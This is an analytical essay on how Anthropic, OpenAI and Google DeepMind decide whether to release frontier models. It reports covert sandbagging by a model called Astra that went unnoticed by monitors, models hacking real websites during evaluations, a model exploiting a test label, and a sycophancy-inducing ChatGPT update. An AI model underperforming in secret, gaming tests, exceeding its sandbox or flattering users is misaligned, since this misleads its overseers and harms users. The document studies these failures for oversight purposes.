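Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four capability thresholds:

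- significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
- having enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams, with AI research as the current focus

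The fourth threshold is the most quantitative. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI progress at double its normal rate, probably because of automation.

Suppose developers use 3 times as much computing power in a normal year as in the year before, and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain. At double that rate, they would make two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. But applying the threshold still requires someone to estimate the normal rate, forecast the new one and judge whether automation explains the difference. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

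Anthropic does most of its assessment in risk reports. Its experts draft a report on what its models can do, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. Colleagues check the draft for gaps and weak methods. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

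They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint board members. These two bodies usually just receive the report, but it needs their approval if a major part of its case is that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. This exception is sensible because a company could use that argument to justify almost anything. The policy gives neither body a specific veto over other reports, although a board can normally overrule its chief executive.

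### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model gained a certain dangerous ability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. Version 3.0 kept the idea of thresholds but changed what follows from them in three main ways.

Anthropic separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the threshold on new biological weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, and to advise governments on detecting the most likely threats. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get reliable help from its models or steal them. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet its industry recommendations alone.

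Second, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with every new model. It still publishes a system card with each release, and it must publish a separate risk analysis for any model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Smaller upgrades can wait for the next regular report. If a report came out on 30 March and the company released a modest upgrade in April, the next full report might not appear until the end of September.

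Third, the main formal decision became whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these reports. Version 3.0 also introduced a public "roadmap" of safety goals. Anthropic promises to grade itself on these goals but doesn't treat them as binding.

One of the two main reasons Anthropic (2026) gives for the new approach is that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

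The other reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if it stopped to build better protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also notes that the strongest security in its old plans might be impossible for one company, and cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

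People who relied on the old policy have good reason to object. By Anthropic's account, its existing safeguards were affordable, but those for more dangerous models might not have been. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive, which is when Anthropic loosened its promise. The new wording is also hard to enforce, because a "strong argument" that a model is safe is about as vague as OpenAI's standard, and one of the two people who must accept the argument is also responsible for Anthropic's commercial success.

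When test results were inconclusive, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, so the old policy could still protect people. The unclear results mainly made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

The argument about competition is better, because a pause by one careful company could do little good if its rivals released similar models a month later. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, including when it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But the company would have to judge that it was far enough ahead, which may rarely happen in such a close race.

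Anthropic began removing the numerical parts of its policy before version 3.0. In October 2024, it dropped its requirement for evaluations specified in advance, along with rules such as a sixfold buffer for testing models before they reached a threshold. It explained that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine the right buffer. The 2026 version reflects what the company knows more accurately, but it constrains the company less. An outsider could have shown that Anthropic had broken a rule about named safeguards, but it is much harder to show that two executives were wrong to find an argument convincing.

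Outside review could make up for some of this. Anthropic must obtain one when a risk report both covers models past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The trust can also request a review, and it approves the reviewers. The research group METR published a review in October 2026.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It runs early warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold intended to flag a model before it reaches one of these levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, the company writes a safety case for any model that reaches a level, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The company also planned safety cases for some large internal uses of models that can speed up AI research.

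An earlier version, from February 2025, gave examples of councils that could approve the company's response to an alert, including its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council. The framework does not identify one executive who makes the final decision or a body that can overrule that decision. Outsiders therefore have a harder time knowing whom to hold responsible for a bad release than they do at OpenAI or Anthropic.

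### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, and its release is the best available example of a frontier gate under strain. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was only High. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks of every level of severity.
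- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

Neither condition contains a number. OpenAI left the people assessing the model to judge how many systems count as "many".

#### The tests

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports first testing the model on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software Chrome uses to run code on web pages. A model gets partial credit for each stage of an attack and full credit if it can run arbitrary code. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning setting.

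The perfect score is limited evidence of Astra's abilities because the test was saturated and the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different 2024 flaw that it recalled. This is still a successful attack on old software, but it is weaker evidence that Astra can find new flaws.

OpenAI built a new version of the test with 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra succeeded much more often than Sol while writing far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which the test didn't require.

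The expert assessments came closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and could supervise but not offer ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account in no more than 12 hours.

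Outside testers had more mixed results. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest tasks. A browser and an operating system are also arguably not "many" systems. OpenAI could have used these facts to argue for a rating of High, and it deserves credit for choosing the more cautious rating.

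#### The delay

OpenAI's first conclusion, reached on the night of 6 August, was that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. It had also told the US government that it planned to delay the release. A White House official said it had done so voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

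OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an earlier cybersecurity evaluation. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explained that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical on 1 September and released the model two days later.

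Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is debatable. The 2025 version calls for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified the safeguards and security it needs. OpenAI paused work that fell short of its new rules but continued smaller-scale work that met them. It can reasonably argue that those rules were the specification the framework called for.

But the framework has no published standard for Critical safeguards to compare them with, because its detailed examples cover only High. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and on 18 August it still described that update as future work. So OpenAI did delay, but it wrote the conditions for ending the delay while the delay was under way.

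#### The safeguards

OpenAI then had to show that Astra wouldn't help attackers or launch attacks on its own. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol.

The improvement is large, but the comparison may overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI says that other AI models wrote many of the jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were expected to score low. The 8.5% also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests would succeed in practice, because real users face further protections, such as software that blocks harmful replies, and most never try a jailbreak.

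To test whether models would attack systems unprompted, OpenAI gave them very hard or impossible hacking exercises and left open a way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra did not try it in any.

OpenAI reads a model's written reasoning to check for misbehaviour, but its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this has become less reliable with Astra. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, the monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

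This weakens every low score in the assessment, because a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra underperforms unless instructed to, and its general tests found Astra better behaved than Sol. But the monitoring result got worse between two models, and OpenAI did not publish a level at which it would have stopped the release.

The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal report on all these safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Astra went on general release on 3 September with limits on its hacking skills. Vetted defenders can apply for more access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that involve writing a trial attack to prove that a flaw is real, the ordinary version succeeds 2.4% of the time and the Daybreak Blue version 92%. The safeguards therefore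 depend heavily on how well OpenAI vets applicants.

### Which steps had a numerical limit

OpenAI published numerical results at nearly every stage of Astra's assessment, but limits at only some of them.

| Step | Result for Astra | Published limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: public test | 100% | None |
| Cybersecurity: newer internal test | Much better than Sol | None |
| Cybersecurity: expert assessment | Broke into a browser and an operating system | None; two written conditions |
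| Biology: four tests for High | Above the limit on three | 31%, 54%, 80% and 36.4% |
| Biology: four tests for Critical | Past the limit on none | A different score for each test |
| Refusing jailbreaks for hacking | 91.5% | None |
| Catching deliberate underperformance | Under 11% in the hardest condition | None |
| Overall safeguards | Leadership found them sufficient | None |

The biology tests are the closest thing here to a quantitative sign-off. One of them has 322 questions about problems in virus experiments. In an earlier study, 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on it, and a virologist at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31% as an estimate of the 80th percentile and made it the limit, which Astra exceeded with a score of 55.78%.

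People still had to make choices that could change a result. Astra scored 63.33% on a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the limit of 80%. But it refused to answer many of them, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. This is the right choice for a safety test, because a jailbreak might get the model to answer, but a company that wanted a lower rating could have defended using the lower score.

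The limits for Critical are more subjective. OpenAI based three of the four on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it concedes that setting them is difficult. Astra scored 0.40 on predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, far enough below the limit of 0.60 that a slightly different limit wouldn't have mattered. But if a future model scores 0.58, the choice between a limit of 0.55 and one of 0.60 could determine whether the company has to pause development.

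Reading a model's transcripts can also reveal that its score is misleading. In one biology test, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some early versions of the model had worked out the number from a label in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI has now retired this test.

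OpenAI has been more willing to give numbers for its safety measures during development. In August it set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. By November it had a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

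The rule for serious alerts is good because doubt leads to a pause, but when deciding on a release, people with an interest in launching decide how much doubt is acceptable.

### How the gates compare with reflective checklists

Reflective checklists cover many more kinds of harm than these gates, while the gates have far better evidence and a clearer decision-maker.

| | Reflective checklists | OpenAI | Anthropic |
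|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Fairness, dependence, misuse, failure and many others; rarely dangerous capabilities | Severe harm from biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Catastrophe from chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, or automated research |
| Evidence | Written answers and discussion, sometimes with test results | Automated tests, expert assessments and attacks on the safeguards | Evaluations and evidence about safeguards, combined in a written argument |
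| Decision-maker | Often the product team or its managers | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must approve in some cases |
| Stopping rule | Usually none | No release of a High or Critical model until leadership finds the safeguards sufficient | No fixed score; the two executives must find the risk assessment adequate, with promises to delay in certain competitive situations |
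| Publication | Usually internal | System card with major releases; full safeguards report stays internal | System card with each release; risk report every three to six months, with redactions |

The companies cover different risks because they chose them in different ways. OpenAI's framework covers only harms on an enormous scale, and in 2025 the company removed persuasion because it didn't fit the framework's criteria. OpenAI still tests for some everyday harms outside the framework. For example, Astra's system card includes results on emotional reliance among users under 18, where Astra did better than Sol. But OpenAI published no score that Astra had to reach on these tests.

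A company that built the companion chatbot on Astra could therefore cite a thorough safety assessment that had almost nothing to do with lonely adults. The team would still have to decide how the chatbot should reply when a user says goodnight.

Quantitative release gates rest on clearly stronger evidence than reflective checklists do. OpenAI needed specialists and secure computers to find out that Astra can break into a browser in 41 hours, and one part of the jailbreak testing took about 200,000 hours of processor time.

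The last stage of a frontier release gate looks much more like a reflective checklist. In its risk reports, Anthropic must explain which threats it considered, how well its protections work, what has changed since the last report, and whether the benefits justify the risks. These are open questions that need written answers, and the last can't be answered with a number. The gates also require a named person to accept the answers before the company goes ahead.

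As with product reviews at ordinary technology companies, one weakness of these processes is that the final decision usually belongs to someone who wants the product to succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic both give other employees some way to object. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations. Anthropic must show the full risk report to at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, with protection from retaliation.

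These readers are valuable because many of them know enough to recognise a bad argument, and they see information the company leaves out of its public version. A smaller company could do the same at almost no cost by letting everyone who worked on a product read the checklist answers before launch.

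## How much of a frontier sign-off is measured, and how much is judged?

Frontier developers measure a great deal before they release a model, but people judge what the results mean overall. In 2026 Anthropic changed its published position on two major risks, misaligned models and automated AI research. Neither change was prompted by a test score crossing a limit.

### A strong argument instead of a deciding test

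Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It can't specify the necessary safeguards in advance either. It therefore recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control, but leaves open how.

The argument has to improve as models become more dangerous. While sabotage by a model is only plausible, a developer may be able to rely mostly on what the model can't do. Later, the developer would probably need several kinds of evidence, such as tests of whether the model could sabotage something unnoticed, monitoring of its use inside the company, and signs that it doesn't tend to deceive people. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether AI systems have manipulated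 the evidence itself.

Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to judge the arguments, ideally under national regulation and until then through auditors or standards bodies. For now, two of its own executives usually judge them. Relying on judgment is reasonable for a company that doesn't know which tests will still be useful in a year, but if a rule doesn't name a test, no test score can show that the company broke it.

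### One claim from a safety case

Anthropic sets out its argument in its risk reports. The second, *Risk Report* (August 2026), covers the period up to 15 July, and its section on misalignment works as a safety case.

Anthropic calls a model's internal processing misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model, though honest mistakes don't count. The main worry is that a model with wide access inside a company could skew safety research, plant a backdoor for a future model or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic lists eight such routes to catastrophe.

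It then breaks the risk into three factors:

> expected harm = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic applies this separately to known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear in only a few. Eight numbered claims support the result. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they probably couldn't deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to test and monitor them.

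The evidence for Claim 1 concerns skills a model would need to hide what it was doing. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the results in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the models are bad at reasoning without writing their reasoning down, keeping things out of the reasoning they do write, disguising their actions, and choosing when to act.

These results come from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Anthropic would therefore see poor results from both a harmless model and one that was very good at hiding its capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but is sceptical of the evidence for it.

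Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that many of its other claims would then fail. Several of those claims are that Anthropic looked for a problem and didn't find it, which is reassuring only if the models can't hide the problem. Anthropic still concludes that strong covert capabilities are "unlikely", but gives no probability.

The other claims also use words where the formula seems to call for numbers. Claim 3 is that unknown and widespread misalignment is "very unlikely", and Claim 6 is that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 70%, and another takes them to mean 5% and 55%. Both could agree with the report's wording, but the first would get a 0.3% chance of unmitigated misalignment and the second would get 2.25%, more than seven times as much.

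Percentages would expose this disagreement, though they could also make guesses look like measurements. For example, in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that its training tasks were too narrow to encourage the model to seek power, but it had no satisfactory definition of "narrow". It gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, the code for the tasks and asked it to rate each one from 0 to 100 for this danger. Apart from a few tasks that the rater failed to process, none scored above 18.

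This is a sensible way to find the most worrying tasks, and anyone with the code could repeat it. But the figure of 18 comes from one model's subjective ratings, on a scale that nobody has checked against the effects of training on such tasks.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic described the risk of misalignment in similar terms for most of a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it very low but "not fully negligible". The report on Opus 4.6 reached nearly the same verdict. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it changed the rating to "low".

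Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz counts 141,006 test runs in which models had internet access that Anthropic hadn't intended, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites.

The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began checking its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that the environment was simulated and published the package.

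These incidents weaken the safety case, even though none came close to a catastrophe. Much of the case assumes that Anthropic would notice if its models did something seriously wrong. But the evidence of these incidents went unnoticed in its own transcripts for months, so a model wouldn't have needed covert capabilities to escape attention.

By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic believes that its arguments probably still support "very low" and chose "low" as a precaution. It was right to err on the side of caution, but this means that the company's judgement led to a different rating from its formal argument. Mowshowitz also points out that the overall risk could never have been "very low", because Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium". Because Anthropic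 doesn't strictly define these levels, an outsider can't show that either rating is wrong.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic responded to the incidents by pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks, building an automated monitor for that training, and extending monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build chemical and biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. In August, Anthropic corrected its February rating for known weapons of these kinds from "very low" to "low". More careful reasoning in February might not have helped, because the missing information was which conversations the filters covered. The checklist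 item "List every use of the model for which the filter is off" might have revealed the gap if someone had checked.

The step most like a reflective checklist is the review Anthropic does before its own staff start using a new model widely. Anthropic did this review for Model 2, an internal model that is slightly more capable than Mythos 5 and that it has no plans to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). The reviewers have to decide whether the model is safe enough for internal use before they have used it at scale.

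Mowshowitz reports that the review is much shorter than a full assessment and consists mostly of discussions among key people. Its evidence comes mainly or entirely from earlier versions of the model. As a precaution, Anthropic first used Model 2 only in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but suggests that the full assessment should perhaps come first, since widespread internal use may be the greatest danger.

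### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has more numbers in it than the others, so it best shows how far numbers can settle a decision. The company had doubts about its evidence early on. In the system card for Opus 4.6, it called its capability assessment "difficult and subjective" and promised a separate sabotage report so that compliance with its policy wouldn't depend on such assessments.

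Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, the research group that reviews Anthropic's work, found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, even though Anthropic had given METR extra material that the public couldn't see (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

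#### When the tests run out

In June, METR (2026) tried to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do by testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that none of the public models METR had previously tested had solved. METR couldn't establish an upper limit with these tasks and said it would need to develop harder ones.

The model still misread subtle instructions at times, and on an open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tests alone couldn't support that conclusion, so METR also relied on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

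Anthropic's best task-based tests were saturated by August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, written for cybersecurity readers. Anthropic concluded that it hadn't met the threshold, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)).

It also had a newer test called CoBench. This takes problems from Anthropic's past work that staff have already solved and measures how often a model can find the underlying cause. Anthropic leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mowshowitz gives these results:

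| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's estimate for a model that could fully replace its research staff | 85% |

CoBench comes close to a quantitative sign-off because it has a score, a target and real research problems. But the 85% target is someone's estimate, and no model has yet reached that score and shown whether it can replace the staff.

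The measurements also conflict. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on CoBench but generally did better than an early version of Preview on METR's software tasks. Model 2 made a large jump on CoBench but was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, a lead that Mowshowitz takes to be about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects the index understates the model's abilities because Anthropic built it for particular internal work. That may be right, but deciding which number to believe takes judgement.

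Some of the other evidence was opinion. Mowshowitz notes that a substantial number of engineers were starting to say that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. For robotics, Anthropic reported that AI had accelerated research by about 10%, based on what one interviewee said.

METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1 in September, but it still relied on a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI research capabilities. It used its own tests only to complement this evidence. Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low and judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers.

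#### 1.97 times

Anthropic can also meet the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In August, it estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR had access to the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures.

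In the policy's example, progress at double the normal speed means an 81-fold gain in a year, while progress at 1.97 times the normal speed would mean a gain of about 76-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to be sure which side of such a threshold a company is on. Even a precise estimate would not settle how much of the increase was due to automation.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Even with detailed internal data and a numerical definition, these researchers had to use their judgment.

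#### Declaring the threshold met

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It wrote in the system card that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) was also uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The next day, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

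Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's pace. The policy allows for this, since the threshold applies if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling.

Such a rule makes sense because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. A threshold that waited for measurements would therefore be triggered too late. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

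The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation the way METR checked the August figures. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had more information but couldn't publish forecasts for future models because of Anthropic's redactions. The public therefore learned that the company had met its threshold but didn't see much of the evidence.

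Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic's plans at that point include ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of critical AI development, which other AI systems would search for signs of trouble. The company regards a doubling as an early warning of the acute danger, a gain of between 1,000 and 10 billion times in a year.

At the end of the month, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks. The company's chief executive decided on the delay; it was not a penalty that the threshold had fixed in advance.

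### What a good score can miss

A score can lose its value through contamination as well as saturation. Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, as with the old browser flaw that Astra recalled. OpenAI built a new test to avoid this, but a developer has to keep building new tests, and each one makes it harder to compare the latest model with older models.

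A model's score on the assessment may also improve without any improvement in what the assessment is supposed to measure. Anthropic argues that this hasn't seriously distorted its tests for misalignment. Mowshowitz is less sure, because a company that knows what it will measure tends to optimize for it. The same concern appears in the review of the risk report that Anthropic requested from Claude before publication.

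Tests can also leave out the situation in which a problem appears. When OpenAI released Astra, it had no evidence that the model would underperform without being told to.

In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra had covertly been doing worse work on some safety research. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as AI capabilities research, but only about 10% when it was presented as safety research. Its predecessor, Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

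The underperformance seemed connected to ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The serious problem is that Astra appeared to be trying while it underperformed. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

An average coding score would have hidden the gap, which appears only when someone compares the same work under two descriptions. That comparison was easy to make once somebody had thought of it. A reflective checklist might have prompted the idea if it had included the question "For which kinds of work might the model have a reason not to do its best?", but measuring the answer still required an experiment.

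### METR's verdict on the misalignment argument

An argument without a pass mark needs a critical reader from outside the company. METR provided its assessment of the August safety case on 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments.

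The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

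This is much less reassuring than the agreement on "low" suggests. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, it will rise as models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards don't get any worse. The review also shows that a reader can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. A pass mark can't record that response, which is one of the better reasons for having people write and review safety cases.

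Reviewers need enough time and access to do this properly. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. That makes sense because the most worrying scenarios involve models that a company uses internally, perhaps for months before release or without ever releasing them. The October reviewers expected future reviews to have different terms, and Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators embedded in the company.

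### The case for numbers

Numbers are still better than written arguments for comparing one model with the next. METR gave Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 the same small research task, a race to train a language model on a limited budget. Mythos 5.2's strong performance was one of METR's main reasons for calling it a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers. By contrast, when Anthropic rated Mythos Preview's risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", readers couldn't tell whether the risk had risen by a tenth or tripled.

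Other people can also repeat a measurement. If two teams run the same test in the same way and get very different results, at least one needs to explain its result. But two teams that disagree about whether an argument is strong may have different standards.

The most important advantage of a number is that it is harder to argue away. METR could challenge Anthropic's account of its acceleration because the report gave figures and the policy specified a factor of 2. If the policy had referred only to "worrying acceleration" and the report had called the current pace "moderate", METR would have had no figures to recalculate.

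This works only if the company leaves the limit alone. Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold, or find some other way around it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless. That would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance. They would probably also treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold when it technically hadn't, which protects people. Mowshowitz accepts that a company should sometimes relax a rule when it has good evidence, but wants it to be much more reluctant to do so when a release is near.

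Judgment was protective in the two most cautious ratings of 2026. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on mixed evidence, and Anthropic raised its misalignment rating even though it thought its arguments still supported the lower one. Under a fixed pass mark, neither company could have rated the risk higher than its scores implied. But the word "low" is too loosely defined to have stopped Anthropic from making the opposite choice.

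A safety case can include numbers even if its conclusion is a judgment. Anthropic writes that it would, "if required", invest in further safeguards against the risk that a model might hide a backdoor for a future one. Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to specify when they would be required and what it would then do. The answer could be a score, a number of incidents or a date, and the next reviewer could check whether Anthropic had kept to it.

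## What happened when human reviewers and metrics disagreed?

In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to ChatGPT that did well in tests and pleased trial users, even though some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. The testers were right, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Human judgement failed at Meta, where staff reportedly approved written rules that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. Together the cases support letting a reviewer's concern delay a release with good scores, but not letting a reviewer's approval override bad scores.

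### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI launched it in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in April 2025.

During one stage of training, a model writes replies, OpenAI rates them, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had held back sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users to please them. Each change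 had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Updates went through four kinds of check before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced model designers used the model freely | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
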